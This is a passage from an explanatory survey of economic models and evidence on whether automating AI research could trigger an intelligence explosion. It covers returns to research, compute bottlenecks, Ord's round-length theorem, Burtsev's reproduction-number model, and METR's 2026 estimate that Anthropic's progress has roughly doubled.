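Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers, especially the ceiling. The model doesn't describe how AI would improve software, so it can't predict a new paradigm or when the current one will run out of improvements. It also holds the number of chips constant, which probably makes the forecast too cautious, since companies would keep buying them. On the other hand, the simulated company never pauses to let people understand a new system, test its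 safety or get legal advice, so the results describe how fast progress could go without those delays.

### The objection from diminishing returns

Research gets harder in every field that economists have examined closely, and AI may be no exception. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that areas such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed more and more research to sustain the same rate of progress. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth "a strong assumption", citing a 2024 paper in which the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis. Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, as it does in the model whenever r stays above 1. Genewein and colleagues add that in finite natural systems, this kind of growth usually levels off into an S-shaped curve.

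However, the model already includes diminishing returns. Bloom's finding implies that β is above zero, but progress fizzles only if β is larger than λα. Chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet Forethought cites estimates that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or five times for AI chips. Even if these estimates are too high, as Forethought suspects, r for hardware has been far above 1. Hardware progress caused no explosion because better chips did not take over their designers' work.

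The objection does rule out endless acceleration, because r has to reach zero at the ceiling, and Forethought accepts this. But a burst that fit ten years' worth of progress into one year before ending would still be enormous. How long a burst could last depends on how far AI is from the ceiling when full automation arrives, and there is hardly any evidence about that distance.

### Estimates from 2026

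*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of r by the researchers Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central values for three areas of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, although in two of the three the 90% interval extends well below 1. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper, as did researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who wrote the first Forethought report, are also co-authors, so the paper is not an entirely independent check.

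Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else limited progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They assume no initial jump and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. They average Ho and Whitfill's figures to get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. With Forethought's value of 0.6 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years. The historical data constrain the ratio of λ to β more tightly than either number alone, and the ratio determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly.

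The calculation also leaves out the chips that researchers use for experiments. If labour supplies only half of the research input, and computing power has grown as fast as the number of researchers, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, too low for progress to accelerate. Forethought makes a much smaller deduction, from 4 to 3. It argues that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies can't run more of those than they used to. The difference in how the two estimates treat past experiments is enough to move r across the threshold.

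*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes chips in the research input and estimates the return to research at about 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while researchers and experimental computing power have also roughly tripled. But the published estimates of algorithmic progress that the paper lists range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, which would give a return anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1 in the same formula.

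Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop could sustain itself before full automation. They measure capability on an index that combines many tests, and calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research 15% more productive for this to happen. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% so far, and they think this figure is rising.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to measuring software in numbers of researchers. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI does on the tasks it has mastered, from capability, which determines how many tasks it has mastered. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve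 fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips must be divided among more tasks, leaving less computing power for each.

Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion, which occurs in 49% of simulations. There are no explosions in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but they occur in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Like Chan and colleagues' calculation, the model leaves out limits on experiments. But it does not assume full automation, so researchers can test it against how quickly AI is taking over research tasks now.

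Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also puts the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%. These forecasts draw on much of the same small body of data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

Progress is more likely to accelerate if AI can also speed up work on chips and the rest of the economy. Forethought estimates a 65% chance that better chip technology alone would be enough to cause acceleration, and an 80% chance for greater chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several of these feedback loops together. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which modelled growth becomes infinite.

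### The data behind r

All these estimates rely on indirect measures. Ho and Whitfill count the people who publish papers in a field, as Chan and colleagues explain. This misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, but a broader count would include people whose work had no effect. Most estimates of r measure the computation needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the computation needed to run one. Software and computing power also improved together, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress would have happened without the extra chips. If much of it depended on those chips, r is lower than the historical record suggests.

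The model is also far outside the range in which economists have tested it, because they developed it for inputs and outputs that grow by a few percent a year. In the worked example above, 35 doublings in a year are equivalent to multiplying the AI workforce by 34 billion. The standard equations assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because research only goes faster if people can divide it into useful parts and put the results back together. Even so, it concludes that automating research would probably lead to an explosion.

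More calculations with the same data are unlikely to settle whether r is above 1. AI companies could help by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending to run AI researchers. They also suggest that a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, and measure how much progress each team makes. This would be expensive, but less so if AI agents replaced some of the people. An even cheaper option would be for a company to ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

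## Would limited chips and slow training rounds hold the process back?

Forethought's model of AI research combines labour (L) and computing power (C) as L^α × C^(1−α), so enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. Critics doubt this, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and experiments need chips. If a company gained a million brilliant AI researchers but no extra chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments. Training time could also be a limit, because a better AI system can't help design its successor until its own training is finished.

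### A thousand times more researchers on the same chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If companies respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If they hardly change that ratio, the elasticity is close to zero, and the two inputs are useful only together, like pilots and aircraft.

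The standard formula, with equal weights for computing power C and labour L, is

research output = [½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ is 1 − 1/elasticity. Let C and L both be 1 today, and then multiply the labour by a thousand. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. The bracket comes to 0.5 + 0.0005, and output is 1/0.5005, or just under 2. More labour can only shrink the 0.0005, so output never gets above 2.

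| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (labour can't replace chips at all) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 (Forethought's model) | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2.58 | 330 | 320,000 | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how a software intelligence explosion depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, and progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the familiar condition applies and λα/β must be above 1. If it is above 1, labour can replace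 chips so well that α drops out, and λ/β must be above 1. With Forethought's central values, λ/β is 2.4, while λα/β is 1.2 when chips count for half.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used 27 yearly observations from between 2014 and 2024 on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and the computing power used for training. Over the period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. Their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace chips.

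They then tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may have to test it near full scale, and the largest runs keep growing. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

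Wages have become a smaller share of what these companies spend on research, and the two versions give different results because one considers the price of raw computing power and the other the price of near-frontier experiments. Raw computing power got cheaper, so a growing share of spending on it suggests that companies were choosing it over labour. Near-frontier experiments got more expensive, because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. If companies still spent a growing share on them, they presumably couldn't get the same results by hiring people.

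The data are too limited to choose between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had only a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though that number is central to the second version. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments, which would be nine times as much as on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the elasticity, but a change in the ratio over the years would.

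There is some reason to distrust the higher estimate. If raw computing power were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have barely changed the answer, but it changed it completely. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### The sceptical case

There is no good measurement for AI research, so sceptics use one from another field. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cite an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research is similar, they argue, a software explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. Further acceleration would need more chips, so AI would first have to spread through the semiconductor industry and its suppliers.

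Erdil and Barnett also point out that AI has had the fastest growth in experimental computing power of any software field and the fastest progress, both at about three to four times a year. They argue that this would be an odd coincidence if experiments didn't matter much. They add that by 2025, when they were writing, researchers had already automated a good deal of their programming without any dramatic acceleration in science. That argument is weaker now, because AI does far more of the work than it did then. Erdil and Barnett admit that all their evidence is of low quality. They consider a software explosion unlikely by default, but don't rule it out.

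Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies to that essay. It notes that economists' estimates of the elasticity imply ceilings from about 2 to 100 times the present speed of progress. Those estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas a software explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, which is a poor guide to the effect of making workers smarter or faster. In one survey, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if everyone in a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one.

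The reply's other arguments are about experiments, and some are better than others. AI researchers might learn what they need from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is just as informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed gain like this doesn't change whether an explosion happens. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will behave. AI researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early, which has no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory. That gain also stops growing once the choice of experiments is about as good as it can be.

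A method that halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability lets researchers run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips. The supply of experiments therefore grows as the software improves, as does the supply of AI labour. Sceptics can answer that only experiments near the frontier matter. A better method also makes the largest training run more powerful, so researchers can run no more experiments near that scale than before.

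Forethought has a good response to the objection that too few near-frontier experiments would hold progress back. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. That would be unlikely if the number of these experiments strictly limited progress. The trend is weaker evidence about whether total computing power limits progress, because total computing power grew enormously over the same period.

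Forethought estimates an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, and argues that in this range chips make little difference until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems to understate their effect, because a thousandfold increase in labour already raises output 32-fold at an elasticity of 1 but only 10-fold at 0.83. Forethought puts the chance of a very large software explosion, in which effective training compute rises 100,000-fold in under a year on existing hardware, at 10–40%. Such a rise would equal about five years of progress at the recent rate.

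In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) makes a more recent case against an intelligence explosion. He calculates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He also argues that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and he sees no sign of runaway acceleration. His estimate of the loop's strength draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but the data are so poor that the same model can also support a much smaller gap. Cunningham and colleagues' own rough figures put the loop's strength at 9% per point of capability instead of the necessary 15%, so it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

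Naam expects extremely rapid progress anyway, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list possible bottlenecks in data, training, experiments and the running of AI researchers. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He expects automated research to fit so much progress into one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

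A bottleneck can also come from within the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI that is good at improving one part of the training process but can't improve another. Say each part uses half of the computation. If the AI makes its part 100 times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Improving that part further would add almost nothing. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall until AI learned to improve the other part. Spurts like this seem likely because AI does best where it can easily check whether a change has worked. It is much easier to check whether a model runs faster than whether a new kind of network is better.

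### Why the length of a round matters

Even with plenty of chips, AI can only improve as fast as each generation can build the next. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that most economic models leave this out. Many of them reduce to a single equation:

growth in A per unit of time = k × A^p

Here A is the AI's capability, k is a constant and p is the exponent. An exponent of 1 gives ordinary exponential growth. With any higher exponent, A becomes infinite at a definite date, called a singularity. If A starts at 1, with k = 1 and an exponent of 2, it reaches 2 after half a year, 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years, and infinity after one year.

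When labour is the only research input that grows, the exponent is 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, so it gives the same verdict as the return to research, but it is a different number. (Ord's own symbol for it is r, which invites confusion.)

Nobody in the field seems to expect anything to become infinite. A singularity in a model means that growth becomes extremely fast and that the model must stop being accurate before the date it predicts for the singularity. Ord objects that the equation makes singularities look too easy to reach. It assumes that every tiny gain feeds back into research at once, whereas real improvements arrive in rounds.

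If the exponent is still 2 but gains arrive only at the end of each round, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If a round takes six months, that is a more than three-million-fold improvement in two and a half years. But capability remains finite after any number of rounds. As long as rounds can't get shorter than some minimum length, only finitely many fit before any given date, so there is no singularity however much each one achieves.

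A singularity therefore requires the generation time, the length of one round, to shrink towards zero. Ord's theorem says how fast. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds, and
- the gains in capability add up to infinity.

Ord calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. The gains in the second condition can be tiny, and can even shrink each round, as long as their total grows without limit. Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other.

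In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if computing speed doubled every two years and AI took over the research behind it. After the first doubling, the AI researchers would run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year. The following ones would take half a year, a quarter of a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings would be over by the end of the fourth year.

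Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make a new chip. The first four doublings take as long as before, but every later one takes three months. At the end of year four, computers are 32 times faster instead of infinitely fast, and from then on they get 16 times faster each year. The three-month minimum prevents a singularity, but growth this fast would still overwhelm most institutions.

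The theorem describes what happens in the limit, so it can be a bad guide to the next few years. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. The times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. But if A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two years. In the second loop, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. This loop does have a singularity, about a hundred years away, but the first loop is far more worrying over the coming decade.

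### How long are the rounds?

AI research contains many improvement loops of very different lengths. Replacing the current method of printing circuits on chips takes decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. The longer loops also seem very unlikely to shrink to zero.

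Slow training rounds create a difficulty for forecasts that use doubling times, because a doubling time doesn't distinguish frequent small gains from rare enormous ones. Forethought's central simulation has 35 doublings of software efficiency in a year. If gains could only arrive with a newly trained model, and training one took three months, each model would have to be about 430 times as efficient as the last. The forecast is easier to believe if many improvements can go into existing models without retraining them from scratch.

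Ord thinks a realistic intelligence explosion could go through several phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, capability levels off. The ceiling could be set by the chips, the limits of neural networks or gaps in the training data. It might be far below the limits of intelligence itself, and it could differ from one explosion to another.

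During the second of these phases, the data could easily mislead observers. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the usual economic equation would imply a singularity. But if the same pattern continued indefinitely, growth would keep getting faster without ever reaching one. No measurement over a limited period can show whether a singularity will occur, because the conditions in the theorem depend on the whole future course of the loop. Ord suggests requiring the leading developers to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds are getting shorter and how close they are to a minimum.

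None of this makes self-improvement safe, as Ord stresses, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's worth of progress every year.

### Singularities that depend on the ruler

Some measures of capability can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. An AI that gets 99% of its tasks right makes one mistake in every 100, and at 99.9% it makes one in every 1,000. If it then reaches 100%, the average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite, so a graph of that measure has a singularity, even though the success rate has risen by only a tenth of a percentage point.

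Ord warns that METR's time horizon, a popular measure of progress, behaves a little like this. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. A model with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in the test at any length, but it might still be unable to keep learning after training, and another model might be much better at harder tasks.

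The choice of scale also affects whether growth looks fast. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on Elo, the standard rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, and measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent, the programs have improved exponentially. A logarithmic scale can make faster-than-exponential growth look ordinary, but it can't hide a true singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit in finite time, so does its logarithm.

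Like Tadepalli, Ord notes that the economic models mostly measure efficiency, but he treats them as a rough lower bound because developers could also make the AI more intelligent. The opposite worry is that even unlimited computing power might not help much with tasks whose answers can't be scored automatically. Cunningham and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that AI improves rapidly at optimising algorithms and other easily checked work while its broader abilities and the economy do not accelerate.

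### A reproduction number for AI research

Ord's theorem classifies kinds of growth, but contains no estimate of how long anything would take. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a model with a delay in the feedback loop and runs it from today's AI to superintelligence. Its central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is above 1 when each infection causes more than one other. For AI research, the number is

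(gain in research productivity × share of the gain that gets through) / rate at which research gets harder

Suppose a small improvement in AI could make research 6% more productive, but half of that gain is lost because people reject some of the AI's work, or can't test it or build it into the next system. The improvement has also used up some of the easier ideas, which lowers productivity by 2%. The reproduction number is the remaining 3% gain divided by the 2% loss, or 1.5. Gains grow from one round to the next when this number is above 1, as it is here, and fade when it is below 1.

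In this model, spending more money or hiring more researchers speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number, because the easy ideas also run out sooner. The pace of progress therefore doesn't prove whether AI research has begun to amplify itself. The delay limits how quickly a small extra gain can grow, however fast the research is. In each round of the loop, the gain can grow by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number, so a number of 1.5 and a half-year delay allow at most a 50% increase every six months.

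For the scenarios, Burtsev puts today's AI at 0 on a capability scale, AGI at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the limit of the present kind of AI at 1. Without feedback, AGI arrives in 24 years, in line with surveys of experts. The scenarios all have a half-year delay and differ only in how strongly better AI raises research productivity. The peak reproduction numbers below follow from Burtsev's formula.

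| Scenario | Peak reproduction number | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 72 |
| Weak feedback | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Just above the critical point | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strong feedback | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong feedback | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback shortens the step from AGI to superintelligence even when the reproduction number is below 1, and nothing special happens at 1. With weak feedback, the number never gets near 1, but the step still takes 19 years less. In the third scenario, the number rises slightly above 1 for a while, but it has fallen to about 0.75 by the time AGI arrives and keeps falling. The whole transition to superintelligence therefore happens below 1, and it takes 11.8 years instead of 72.

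This is possible because AI keeps making research more productive even as the gains shrink. In the third scenario, AI has made research between three and four times as productive as it would be without feedback by the time AGI arrives, and about nine times as productive by the time superintelligence does. A reproduction number below 1 means only that research is getting harder faster than AI is making it easier, so progress slows down from a much higher speed.

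Burtsev states that the intervals are not forecasts. No one has measured the strength of the feedback or how quickly research gets harder on this scale, and the positions of AGI and superintelligence on it are arbitrary. Moving superintelligence from 0.8 to 0.7 would cut the no-feedback interval from 72 years to 32. The main scenarios also keep the limit of the scale fixed, although a new kind of algorithm could raise it and start another burst of amplification.

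These scenarios also treat the whole field as a single developer. In a separate set, Burtsev lets several developers learn from one another. None of them has a reproduction number above 1 alone, but the group as a whole can exceed 1 if improvements pass easily between them. An open network of this kind gets from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years with 20% less research effort, compared with 6.1 years for secretive laboratories. The strength of the links is again an assumption. If they are strong enough, measurements inside one company could miss an amplifying loop that runs through the whole industry.

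Chips matter at the end of the process, when they limit what developers can run. Burtsev supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that the supply grows by about 28% a year. If the supply is eight times what AGI needs when AGI arrives, it would take about ten years to reach what superintelligence needs. That is soon enough for the 11.8-year transition, but in the half-year one the software would be ready long before the chips to run it. However, 28% is a very low growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, and at that pace the supply would reach the required level in just over two years.

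## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Every model of self-improvement depends on a figure for how much AI speeds up research, and for years researchers had to guess it. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined the internal records of Anthropic, a leading developer. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

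### Inside Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the team didn't ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's released AI. Donations fund the organisation, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

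Most of the evidence METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index devised by Epoch AI. The index scores models on the same scale even if they took different tests. Analysts do this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test that best explain the results. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method.

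To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. If scores had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, the ratio would be 1.9. That happens to be METR's main result, with October 2025 as the dividing date:

| Method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
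|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

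METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, and included models that the company never released. This makes a large difference, since the public models alone could suggest a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The ratio also assumes that a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as one gained in 2024, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Anthropic's tests are also increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already get nearly everything right, so further progress hardly shows in the scores.

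Faster progress could have causes other than AI. Todd considers two in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*: larger training runs and a company catching up with its rivals. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. AI still can't make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

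*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, along with estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models, because it thought the details could help other developers go faster. The bottleneck analysis is probably the greatest loss for outside researchers, because Anthropic's data might settle whether a shortage of chips for experiments holds research back, which public data can't do.

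Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. One reason to trust it is that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Another is that, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But METR admits that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. In August, Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while the central estimate in its private report, according to Brinsa, was just below two.

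### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Their research may have sped up by less, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes ten days, with five spent on coding and five on reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes 5.6 days, so research speeds up by a factor of 1.8. Even if the coding took no time, the other five days would remain, so research could be at most twice as fast.

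But in this example, the amount of code could never more than double either, because each project needs the same amount and researchers finish at most twice as many projects. Anthropic's contributors produced eight times as much. Thomas Kwa (2026), writing for METR, infers that code can replace other work to some extent. A researcher might, for instance, test five ideas instead of spending a day working out which is the best. In the simplest standard formula,

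research output = (code)^½ × (other work)^½

so eight times the code and the same amount of other work gives √8, or 2.8 times the research.

Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work, using the elasticity of substitution that economists apply to labour and chips. In each case, the coding speed-up has to be whatever would produce eight times the code:

| Elasticity | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
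|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, AI must have made coding enormously faster to explain the eightfold rise, and that frees most of the day for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the rise.

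The result is more sensitive to Kwa's other assumptions. Kwa assumes coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, but is very unsure of that share. If it was 30%, the same simple formula gives 1.9 instead of 2.8. AI also tends to write longer programs. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with Kwa's middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and the gain in research to 2.1. Some of the new code also has little value, such as code for a diagram of task dependencies that nobody would have made by hand. If half of the remaining code were like this, the gain would be only 1.5. Kwa's final estimate is a gain of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree.

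Research speeds up less than researchers' work does, because they still have to share the same chips. Kwa cites a rough formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research about 1.8 times faster, and doubling the pace takes a 3.5-fold gain.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, starting from METR's doubling in the pace of AI progress and inferring how much more research labour it would require. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, whose growth did not speed up. If better software used to supply half of the progress, it must now improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software research needs both labour and experiments.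 If they count equally, tripling its pace without extra chips for experiments takes nine times the labour.

Cotra's range at this step is four to nine, which she then raises to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. A tenfold gain of this kind is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside the company, which is different from having ten times as many staff.

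These two calculations are hard to reconcile. If Kwa's figure of 2.8 is used in Cotra's chain of reasoning, software improves 1.7 times as fast and overall progress is only about a third faster. The dates explain part of the gap. Kwa's figure covers April to June, while METR's assessment runs to October, and code per person had already risen from 2.5 to 8 times the old level in the six months before June. Kwa also assumes that AI helps only with code. But the published evidence can't rule out that the doubling is an overestimate too.

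### What researchers feel and what trials find

Cotra finds support for the tenfold estimate in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own gain at about 12 times. Such reports have a poor record. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower on average.

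That trial tested the AI of early 2025 on people who were partly new to it, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The misjudgement is the more lasting lesson. METR has since surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who estimated their gain at around two times. METR could not check this estimate with another trial, because too many developers wanted to keep using AI. Their reluctance is a sign that AI has become useful, but it leaves researchers without a comparison group.

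Anthropic's staff surveys have further problems. In March 2026 the median respondent reported a fourfold gain in output. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asks exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) criticised the survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic also seems to have discounted the fourfold figure. By Greenblatt's formula, a true fourfold gain would more than double the pace of research, but in April the company said its acceleration was "well short of" a doubling.

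Surveys have one advantage over benchmarks in that they concern real work. They would be more useful if companies asked the same people the same question every quarter, because the answers of an employee who consistently overestimates the gain from AI by a factor of three could still show whether it was rising.

### Longer tasks, and harder ones to mark

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the best-known outside measure. In their 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

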